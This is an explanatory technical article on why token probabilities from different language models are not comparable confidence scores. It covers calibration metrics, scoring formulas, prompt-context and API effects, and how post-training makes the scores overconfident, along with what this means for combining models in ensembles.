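# Why token probabilities from different language models are not comparable confidence scores, and what follows for ensembling

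## Token probabilities, confidence and calibration

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a symbol, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of them. At each step, the model uses the preceding text to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the token probability, and then picks one token. Many people read this probability as the model's confidence, so they trust an answer at 0.98 more than an answer at 0.70.

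Treating token probabilities as confidence matters most in an ensemble, which puts the same question to several models, called members, and combines their outputs into one. Members can disagree, so the ensemble needs a rule for which answers count more. Token probabilities are convenient for this because the models already compute them and they always lie between 0 and 1, but 0.98 from one model and 0.70 from another may not be on the same scale.

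### From logits to probabilities

A model's network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces one number for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers, the logits, can be positive or negative and of any size. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}},$$

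where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities come out at about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out, so a logit means something only relative to the others. Multiplying is another matter. Double the three logits to 8, 4 and 2, and the top probability rises from 0.84 to 0.98. The order of the tokens is the same as before, and no new information about the question has come in. Two models can therefore agree on the favourite, and on the order of everything below it, and still attach very different numbers to it. (Temperature scaling, a correction that comes up later, exploits this by dividing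 a model's logits by one fitted number.)

### What training rewards

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict existing text. For each token in that text, the loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

This loss rewards accurate frequencies. Suppose that after a certain phrase, writers continue with a certain token 70% of the time, and that the model gives that token probability $q$. The part of the average loss that depends on $q$ is

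$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at exactly $q = 0.7$. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule: any number other than the true frequency does worse on average. So training does push models towards probabilities that match how often things happen. What has to happen, though, is that a given token comes next. Aboulalaâ stresses that this is a different event from the truth of the sentence, and that getting the first frequency right guarantees nothing about the second. A falsehood that many people write is a likely continuation.

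*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites earlier work which found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas seldom mention their colour. Aboulalaâ cites a theorem by Kalai and Vempala which shows that a model whose probabilities match its training text must still produce some falsehoods, however clean that text is. The minimum rate is roughly the share of facts that appear in the text exactly once.

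Wagner and Abend extend the argument with the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that continues ordinary text about the coin will write "heads" as often as people do, which may be more than 70% of the time. A model that has learned to give the best answer should predict heads every time, so its token probability for "heads" should be near 1. Neither number is the 0.70 that a user wants. Wagner and Abend conclude that a question-answering model is not faulty just because its token probabilities exceed its accuracy, since the two were never supposed to match. They would prefer models to state probabilities explicitly.

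The training objective doesn't guarantee that token probabilities match the truth, though in practice they sometimes match it rather well. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined base models, which have been trained only to predict text. It reports that their probabilities were remarkably close to their accuracy on open-ended questions, even after different wordings of the same answer were grouped together. A token probability is therefore evidence about correctness, but the quality of that evidence varies and has to be measured. A later section discusses why some models keep this property and others lose it.

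### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 read as the chance that an answer is correct. A raw score is a confidence score taken from token probabilities without correction. In the simplest case, the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and the raw score is the probability it assigns to that letter.

Scores are calibrated when they match accuracy: of the answers with a score of 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise for every other value. In symbols,

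$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p.$$

This is a statement about groups of answers. It cannot tell anyone whether a particular answer at 0.8 is one of the good ones.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. A calibrated score does not necessarily discriminate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard counterexample, a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A score can also discriminate without being calibrated. If a model gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, it ranks them perfectly, but its scores are badly inflated.

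The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar score (0.9 to 1.0, say), takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean score in that bin. The best possible ECE is zero. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

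The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and always claims 25% confidence would average a score of 0.1875. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence on 200 hard or unanswerable questions, and five of the models did worse than that.

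Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the fraction of such bets won, with ties counting as half a win. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

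Three invented sets of scores show how the measures can disagree. Each covers 20 answers, 14 of them correct, and the ECE uses ten equal bins.

| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on the correct answers, 0.98 on the wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 on ten answers (nine correct), 0.50 on the other ten (five correct) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

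ECE is the same for the first and third rows, although the third is plainly more useful. The Brier score differs because it reflects both calibration and how well the confidence scores separate answers by accuracy. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, a credit (the "resolution") for sorting answers into groups of differing accuracy, and a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. The constant here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The first row has no penalty and no credit, so its score is 0.21. The third row also has no penalty, but its two groups each lie 0.2 away from the overall accuracy of 0.7, so a credit of 0.2² = 0.04 lowers its score to 0.17.

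The second row has the worst Brier score but is the easiest to fix. Anyone with a few labelled answers could spot the pattern and map 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0. Rescaling can't fix the first row because its scores are all the same.

Real scores can also have a low ECE without separating true statements from false ones well. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, scored 48,680 true and false statements, the same ones translated into eight languages. Their own score compares the probability a model gives a statement after a text that introduces a fact with the probability it gives after one that introduces a falsehood. In English, this score had an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.78. In Hindi, the ECE improved to 0.06, but the AUROC fell to 0.58, not far above chance. The Hindi scores probably stayed close to the overall share of true statements, like the constant 0.7 in the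 table. Averaged across the languages, the plain probability of the whole statement had an ECE of 0.13, which would look decent on its own, but an AUROC of only 0.57.

A model may also have a lower ECE than another only because it made fewer mistakes. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model gives every answer the same score $q$ and has accuracy $a$, its ECE is $|a - q|$. If two models both give every answer a score of 1.0, their confidence scores are identical, but the more accurate model has the lower ECE. In the paper's experiments, larger accuracy gaps between two models tended to go with larger ECE gaps in favor of the more accurate one (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons).

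All of these measures also apply to confidence that a model states in words, such as "I am 80% sure". Stated confidence is a different signal from token probability, and the two can differ for the same answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that eleven models stated 88% confidence on average but were right only 79% of the time.

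### Models A and B

The running example is a pair of imaginary models, A and B. Answers to which A gives a raw score of 0.98 are right 79% of the time, while answers to which B gives a raw score of 0.70 are right 84% of the time. At these scores, A is overconfident by 19 percentage points and B is underconfident by 14. A user who picks the answer with the higher raw score gets A's, which is less likely to be right.

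How bad is the mistake? If A and B give different answers to a question, at most one of them is right, so 79% and 84% cannot both hold on the questions where they clash. But suppose that their errors are independent, and consider the cases where exactly one is right. The chance that it is A is

$$\frac{0.79 \times 0.16}{0.79 \times 0.16 + 0.84 \times 0.21} \approx 0.42.$$

Applied to the raw scores, 0.98 for A and 0.70 for B, the same formula gives 0.95, which is near certainty about A when the result should have been a mild preference for B. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) uses this formula to settle disagreements between two models, but corrects each model's scores first.

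A and B might each rank their own answers perfectly, yet have scores that can't be compared with each other. If both models were calibrated, a score of 0.9 from either would mean a 90% chance of being correct, and the comparison would be sound on average. Picking the more reliable answer by its higher score doesn't require calibration, however. If both models' scores are 10 points too high throughout, the higher score still belongs to the more reliable answer. Errors in the comparison come from differences between the models' distortions, so raw scores can work well in an ensemble whose models share the same distortion.

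Users can rarely look up these distortions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks for each family, but no calibration results.

### Where the scores enter an ensemble

In their survey of the field, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, sort ensembles by whether the combining happens before, during or after the models write their answers. Token probabilities can play a part in several of these designs, and four of them matter here:

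- If the possible answers form a fixed list, as in a multiple-choice test, the ensemble can average the members' probabilities for each option and take the option that comes out highest.
- If each member writes a whole answer of its own, the ensemble can keep the answer with the highest score, or hold a vote in which the scores serve as weights.
- In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a costlier one takes over when the first model's score is low.
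- Members can also write one text together, merging their probabilities for the next token at every step.

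## Reading a confidence score from a model's tokens

Most rules for combining answers need one number per answer, but a model's output comes with one probability per token, so someone has to decide which tokens to use and how to combine their probabilities. For a single short answer, the usual choices can give scores from 0.40 to 0.85.

### Answers of one token

For a multiple-choice question, the score takes the probabilities of the option letters at the point where the answer begins and divides the chosen one by their sum. For answer B,

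$$s_{\text{option}} = \frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})+P(\text{C})+P(\text{D})}.$$

The division, called renormalisation, is needed because the model also gives some probability to tokens that are not options, such as a "The" starting a sentence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* notes that next-token calibration is meaningful here because the whole response is one token.

Renormalising hides how much probability the letters had originally. Suppose one model gives 0.75 to B and 0.25 to the other letters, while another gives 0.03 to B, 0.01 to the other letters and 0.96 to "The". B scores 0.75 in both after renormalising, but the second model was very unlikely to reply with a letter at all. To guard against this, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, wrote four versions of their prompt and looked for the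 one that put the most probability on the letters. They also cite earlier evidence that models favour certain option positions, so part of a letter's probability may have nothing to do with the option's content.

Option scores can help predict whether a model's answers are correct even when the scores are miscalibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2025) tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found all of them miscalibrated. In the models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than correct ones. More accurate models had scores that predicted correctness better, but accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. A strong ensemble member's option scores therefore probably rank its own answers well, but its accuracy is little guide to whether the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct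 90% of the time.

### Answers of several tokens

For a longer answer, the textbook score is the product of the token probabilities. If the answer consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, then

$$s_{\text{product}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid \text{context}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, call this the simplest of the 34 measures they compared for models that process images as well as text. It has a clear meaning, the probability that the model generates exactly this string when it samples each token according to the token probabilities. Its weakness is that it shrinks as the string gets longer, even when every token is highly probable. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and a hundred tokens at 0.99 each give 0.37.

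The usual remedy is the length-normalised score, which is the geometric mean of the same probabilities:

$$s_{\text{geo}} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid \cdot)\Bigr)^{1/m} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(t_i \mid \cdot)\Bigr).$$

A sequence of ten tokens at 0.95 each now scores 0.95, and so does a sequence of a hundred. But the score is no longer the probability of any event, and every easily predicted token raises it.

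How many easy tokens an answer contains depends partly on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and different model families use different ones. For example, suppose two models answer "Reykjavík". The first has the whole word in its vocabulary and gives it a probability of 0.60. The second needs three tokens, with probabilities 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99, because the first token nearly determines the other two. The products, 0.60 and 0.59, correctly reflect that the models are equally unsure. But the geometric means are 0.60 and 0.84, so the second model looks much surer only because its vocabulary lacks the word. An ensemble that picks the answer with the highest geometric mean would favor the second model for that reason alone.

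The product works better in this comparison because both models wrote the same string. If one had written a full sentence, each extra word would have lowered its product. The product therefore suits short answers in a fixed form, while the geometric mean is easier to defend when lengths vary a lot. Neither makes scores comparable between models with different tokenizers and different habits of phrasing.

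Other scores use only part of the answer. The probability of the first token, $P(t_1)$, takes little compute and works when that token determines the answer. It fails when the answer opens with "The", or when "New" could lead to New York or New Delhi. The probability of the least likely token, $\min_i P(t_i)$, can reveal a doubtful name or date in an otherwise fluent sentence. But an unusual, harmless word also lowers this score, and a long answer is more likely to contain one.

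A more targeted option is to use only the tokens that carry the answer, called the key span, and take the product or geometric mean of their probabilities. In one version, Smith and Ferrie prompt the model to identify the key part of its response, then read the token probabilities there. This requires an extra query. The model may also mark the wrong part, or ensemble members may mark different spans for the same answer, such as "Reykjavík" and "Reykjavík, Iceland".

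The spread is easy to see on one invented reply, "It is Reykjavík", with token probabilities 0.70, 0.98, 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.40 |
| Product over the key span ("Reykjavík") | 0.59 |
| Least likely token | 0.60 |
| First token | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean over the key span | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.85 |

Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, compared five of these formulas (all but the two for the key span) on real models. The gap in ECE between the best and worst formula ranged from 0.15 to 0.29 across models. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports the same range. It appears to be the finished version of a paper that Sneiderman's post announced as *Calibration Under API Logprob Truncation*, so both are probably reporting the same finding.

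### One answer, many wordings

All of these formulas score a string, but users care about its meaning. A model can say "Reykjavík", "It is Reykjavík" or "The capital is Reykjavík", and its probability for the answer is the sum over all such wordings. If it gives these three 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, its probability for the right city is 0.90, but no single wording's token probabilities multiply to more than 0.45. Another model that always answers with only a city's name, and gives "Reykjavík" 0.80, appears nearly twice as confident even though its probability for the right city is lower.

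Instructing the model to reply with only the name reduces the problem, because it leaves fewer natural wordings. Another approach, claim-conditioned probability, sorts the likely alternatives for each token into those that agree with what the model wrote and those that contradict it, so that a choice between synonyms need not count as doubt. It then multiplies the results over the answer. Müller and colleagues tested this method in a benchmark of 685,000 long answers to mostly scientific questions and found that the product was still badly calibrated.

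Only one of the four methods tested produced calibrated scores. It draws ten answers to the same prompt, groups them by their final answer and uses the share that agree as the score. This avoids the wording problem, since differently worded answers land in the same group, but the score is no longer a token probability and drawing ten answers multiplies the compute needed.

### Asking the model whether its answer is right

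P(True) gets back to a single token by a different route. As Müller and colleagues describe it, Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022 to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of the "True" label, renormalised over the two labels:

$$s_{\text{P(True)}} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

The length of the original answer and the competition between its wordings no longer enter the formula. But each answer needs a second query, and the score now depends on how the model judges answers as well as on how it produces them. Smith and Ferrie also say that this approach works poorly with models that reason before replying. One of their variants searches the reply for a "True" or "False" token and reads the probability at that position.

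These scores also tend to cluster near 0 and 1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recorded the probability of "yes" in yes/no verdicts on solutions to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 96% of Gemma 3's verdicts were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and its 1,319 verdicts had only 144 distinct values. For Llama 3.1, the share was 75%, with 688 distinct values. An ensemble that picks the answer with the highest P(True) from models like these would often have to choose between scores as close as 0.998 and 0.999, or break a tie. A cut-off such as 0.98 would also fall at very different points in the two models' distributions.

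### Scores after written reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final letter is then conditional on that reasoning. If $r$ stands for a piece of reasoning, the model's overall probability for answer $a$ to question $q$ is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r),$$

where the sum runs over everything the model might have written on the way. The final token shows only the last factor, for the one $r$ that the model happened to write. Suppose that a model reasons its way to B in six attempts out of ten and to C in the other four, and that each attempt ends with "so the answer is" followed by the letter at 0.99. Every attempt scores 0.99, but the model arrives at B only 60% of the time. The doubt was in the reasoning, and by the time the model wrote the letter none was left.

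Models differ in how much uncertainty remains in their final-token probabilities. Müller and colleagues report that gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then put nearly all the probability on a single letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their final probabilities stayed spread out and were about as well calibrated as those of the base models, or better. The authors suspect that differences in training explain this, but they had no access to the details. In an ensemble, a final-token score from gpt-oss and one from Qwen3 may therefore measure different things, even when both models write the same letter after the same prompt.

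### The same answer in different contexts

A token's probability depends on all the text before it, including the instructions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this matters when the answer stays the same. They tested five open chat models of seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on four question sets, giving 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The models replied in free text, mostly with a few words.

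Kim and Kang first prompted each model to answer every question with its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They kept each answer and its mark as right or wrong, then recomputed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities in different scoring contexts. The scoring context is the text that precedes the answer when its token probabilities are read. The bare context contained only the question followed by "Answer:". The original context contained the full prompt and ended with "Guess:", after which the model had originally written its answer. Two other contexts were intermediate between these.

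| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" (bare context) | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Same, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Original prompt, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The mean score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, although the answers and their accuracy did not change. Rescaling the scores could undo that increase but not the rise in AUROC, which occurred in all 20 settings. The context had therefore also changed how the scores ranked the answers.

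Average ECE was still almost the same in the two contexts, 0.309 in the bare one and 0.308 in the original, because the errors had changed sign. The bare score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings, and the original-context score was above accuracy in all 20. Within single settings, ECE changed by 0.287 on average, falling in some and rising in others. The original context usually gave the lower ECE when a model answered more than half the questions correctly, and the bare context always did when it answered fewer than half correctly.

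The instruction to give a short guess accounted for most of the rise, while moving "Answer:" into the model's reply did little. This is probably because a chat model given only a question tends to reply with a sentence, so it assigns a low probability to opening with a bare name, however reliably it can produce that name. Asking for a probability raised the scores but had almost no effect on the ranking.

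Answers score high in the original context partly because the model wrote them there. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers from the same models under the short-guess instruction. In the bare context, the two sets scored almost the same. In the original context, the answers the model had written there scored 0.187 higher on average than the others, and 0.318 higher where the two answers differed. When one member of an ensemble scores another member's answer, the same effect lowers that answer's score, whether or not the answer is true.

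Stated confidence was also unreliable. Its AUROC was 0.702, so it ranked answers better than the bare token score but worse than the original-context score. When Kim and Kang supplied the reference answer and another model's wrong answer to the same question, the models' stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the correct answer on average, and it was lower in 22% of the pairs.

Two other choices had less consistent effects. Using the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean changed ECE by 0.05 to 0.06 on average. This is well below Sneiderman's figures, but the comparison covers only two formulas on short answers. The other choice was whether to accept only exact matches to the reference answer, or also answers that contained it or formed part of it. Requiring exact matches changed the ECE gap between token scores and stated confidence by 0.181 in the bare context and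 by 0.005 in the original one. The stricter marking lowered accuracy. In the bare context, this brought accuracy closer to the token scores, which were too low, and further from stated confidence, which was too high. In the original context both were too high, so both ECEs rose and the gap between them barely changed.

The shift was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, where AUROC rose in only nine of 20 settings. It was also smaller in most models when they answered with the letter of a listed option. In that format, ECE changed by 0.057 or less in four of the five models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two question sets for Qwen3.5-9B. Scores are therefore usually more stable for letters than for phrases, but the exception is large enough that each ensemble member needs its own check. The study did not cover closed models,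 long answers or answers given after reasoning.

Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. When a model scores its own answer, they recommend reading the score in the prompt that produced the answer, because the score ranked answers best there. They also found that a correction fitted in one context does not carry over to another.

### What interfaces return

Anyone who runs an open model can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary. Programs access commercial models through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies, and the provider decides what the API returns. If it returns token probabilities, the reply typically lists the log-probability of each written token and of a few likely alternatives. OpenAI's *Create a model response* uses this format. The usual limit is 20 alternatives per token.

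This limit does little harm to one-token scores. If the missing options hold a share $m$ of the total probability on all the options, leaving them out raises the renormalised score by at most $m$, and options outside the top 20 seldom hold much. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* compared truncated and full lists on four-option questions for four self-hosted models, and ECE changed by at most 0.00006. In *Auditing the Judge*, a top-20 limit changed the AUROC of the yes/no score by less than 0.0001.

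Option letters are more likely to be missing from the returned tokens when a question has more options. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) requested the top 200 tokens and still found every option letter in only 78.6% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. The missing letters had negligible probability, but software still has to assign them a value. *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a forum thread about vLLM, a popular program for running open models, suggests a very low default such as a log-probability of −100, which treats the missing token as nearly impossible. *Auditing the Judge* instead gave a neutral score of 0.5 when neither verdict token appeared.

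The cut-off affects scores that measure how spread out the alternatives are, but not products or geometric means, which need only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. *HALT* (2026) found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. Sneiderman found that the cut-off removed more than 1% of the probability for about one token in five in open-ended text.

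An interface can report token probabilities from before or after it applies the sampling temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before it draws a token. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, which raised the top token in the earlier toy example from 0.84 to 0.98. According to an answer in *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*, another vLLM forum thread, vLLM reports the values from before the temperature is applied. A proposed change to vLLM's code describes a mode that returns them after applying the temperature and any rule that discards unlikely tokens. In that mode, if the rule keeps only the top token, every token in the answer scores 1. Sneiderman also warns that some APIs return raw logits in a field meant for log-probabilities. A positive value is evidence of this error, because the logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero.

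Several leading models return no token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Other features can also prevent a model from returning log probabilities, even with reasoning off. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that both models returned an empty list of log probabilities whenever a fixed output format was on.

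Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models in July 2025. A Google reference page also lists a field for the average log-probability $x$ of a whole answer, from which $e^{x}$ would give the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

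Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's API call Claude models, and lists the log-probability fields as "ignored". A program that requests them gets no error, so an ensemble may run before anyone notices that one member has no scores. The ensemble then needs another signal for that member, such as stated confidence or agreement among repeated answers, and there is no reason to expect that signal to be on the same scale as the other members' token probabilities.

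### Settings to hold fixed

An ensemble cannot give all its members the same tokenizer, unless they come from one family. It can remove many of the other differences before comparing any scores:

- All members should get the same instruction and the same required form of answer, preferably a letter or a short phrase. The same prompt does not guarantee the same context, because a model's chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each message, may add instructions of its own. In Kim and Kang's tests, the Qwen2.5 and Ministral-3 templates inserted default system prompts and those of Llama-3 and Mistral-7B did not.
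- Each score should come from the prompt under which that member wrote its answer, or all members should score the same supplied answers. Mixing the two gives some members the home advantage.
- One formula should apply to everyone, over the same part of the answer. Stray formatting counts as part of the answer unless someone removes it: 342 of Ministral-3-8B's 3,837 answers went into the scoring with asterisks still attached.
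- Option letters need one rule for spelling as well as for gaps. "B" and "B" with a space before it can be separate tokens, so a program that reads only one of them may miss most of the probability.
- Reasoning should be on for every member or off for every member. If it is on, repeated runs will show how much of the doubt the final token misses.
- The sampling temperature should be the same, and so should the point at which the interface reads the probabilities.
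- Whoever tests the scores should mark all members' answers by one rule, and should run a few answers twice with different batch sizes. Qwen3.5-9B's scores changed with the padding that software adds to process several texts at once, so Kim and Kang scored its answers one at a time.

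## Why equal scores from different models mean different things

Equal scores from two models can mean different things even when both models answer the same prompt in the same form and the same formula scores them. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from older models, using practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. Such gaps are due in large part to how developers train the models.

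### What pretraining leaves behind

Pretraining, the first stage of training, rewards matching the text, yet the base models it produces are often calibrated on questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes a reason. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting all its wordings, and such answers are right only 60% of the time. The model's loss would then fall if, whenever its favourite answer totals 70%, it took some probability away from every wording of that answer. Pretraining should find such a simple improvement and remove the mismatch. The paper proves that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. The explanation assumes that pretraining finds all such adjustments, which has only partial theoretical support.

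However, the model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token. To do that, it must already have an estimate of how likely it is to end up at Paris. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France but much less so for a long calculation. According to the paper, a base model should therefore be calibrated when it can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone and the questions resemble its training text. It should be less well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the usual text on these topics is often wrong.

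This was tested in more than 650 evaluations of models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Each model answered each question 50 times. The answers were grouped by meaning, and the score was the share in the largest group. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every case, including those with under a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A score of 0.7 can apparently correspond to a 70% chance of being correct for both a weak base model and a strong one, though the weak one reaches that score less often. However, these scores are shares of repeated answers, which coincide with token probabilities only when the answer is a single token, such as an option letter.

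### How post-training sharpens the scores

Most ensembles combine assistants, which developers make from base models by post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies under the same kind of loss as in pretraining. Reinforcement learning or a related method then trains the model to give replies that people or automatic graders prefer.

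That second step changes what the best probability is. Take a question on which answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has 30%. The pretraining loss is smallest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. But if training pays one point for a right answer, a model that picks A with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the starting probability of answer $a$, $r(a)$ its average reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best new probability is

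$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

If the model starts at 0.70 for A, a penalty weight of 0.4 raises it to 0.86, and a weight of 0.1 raises it to 0.99. Two developers who start from the same base model could therefore end up with these two scores for the same answer, even though its chance of being right is still 70%. Real rewards are more complicated, and some raise confidence for other reasons. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work which found that reward models tend to favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

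OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew wide attention to the effect by showing that the base version of GPT-4 gave well-calibrated probabilities to option letters and that calibration was clearly worse after post-training. Post-training hardly changed average accuracy on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tested, so a drop in ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on six newer open models using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, which separates the effect of training from that of the format.

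| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained without template | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
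| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with post-training, and to 0.22 with both post-training and the template. For an ensemble, the spread matters more than the average. The base models' ECEs ranged from 0.04 to 0.10, so their scores were roughly comparable. After post-training, the ECEs ranged from 0.11 to 0.42.

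Part of the template's effect may come from models giving higher scores to answers presented as their own. In the study, P(True) scores were 0.16 higher on average when the answer was in the model's own turn than when it was in the user's. The difference was 0.07 for Qwen3 30B and 0.31 for Gemma 3 4B, so the size of this bias also varies between ensemble members.

Supervised fine-tuning on its own seems to do little harm to calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and a version that then also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning cut Qwen3-4B's calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its average AUROC from 0.806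 to 0.879, while DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, made its scores less reliable. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B was markedly overconfident after DPO.

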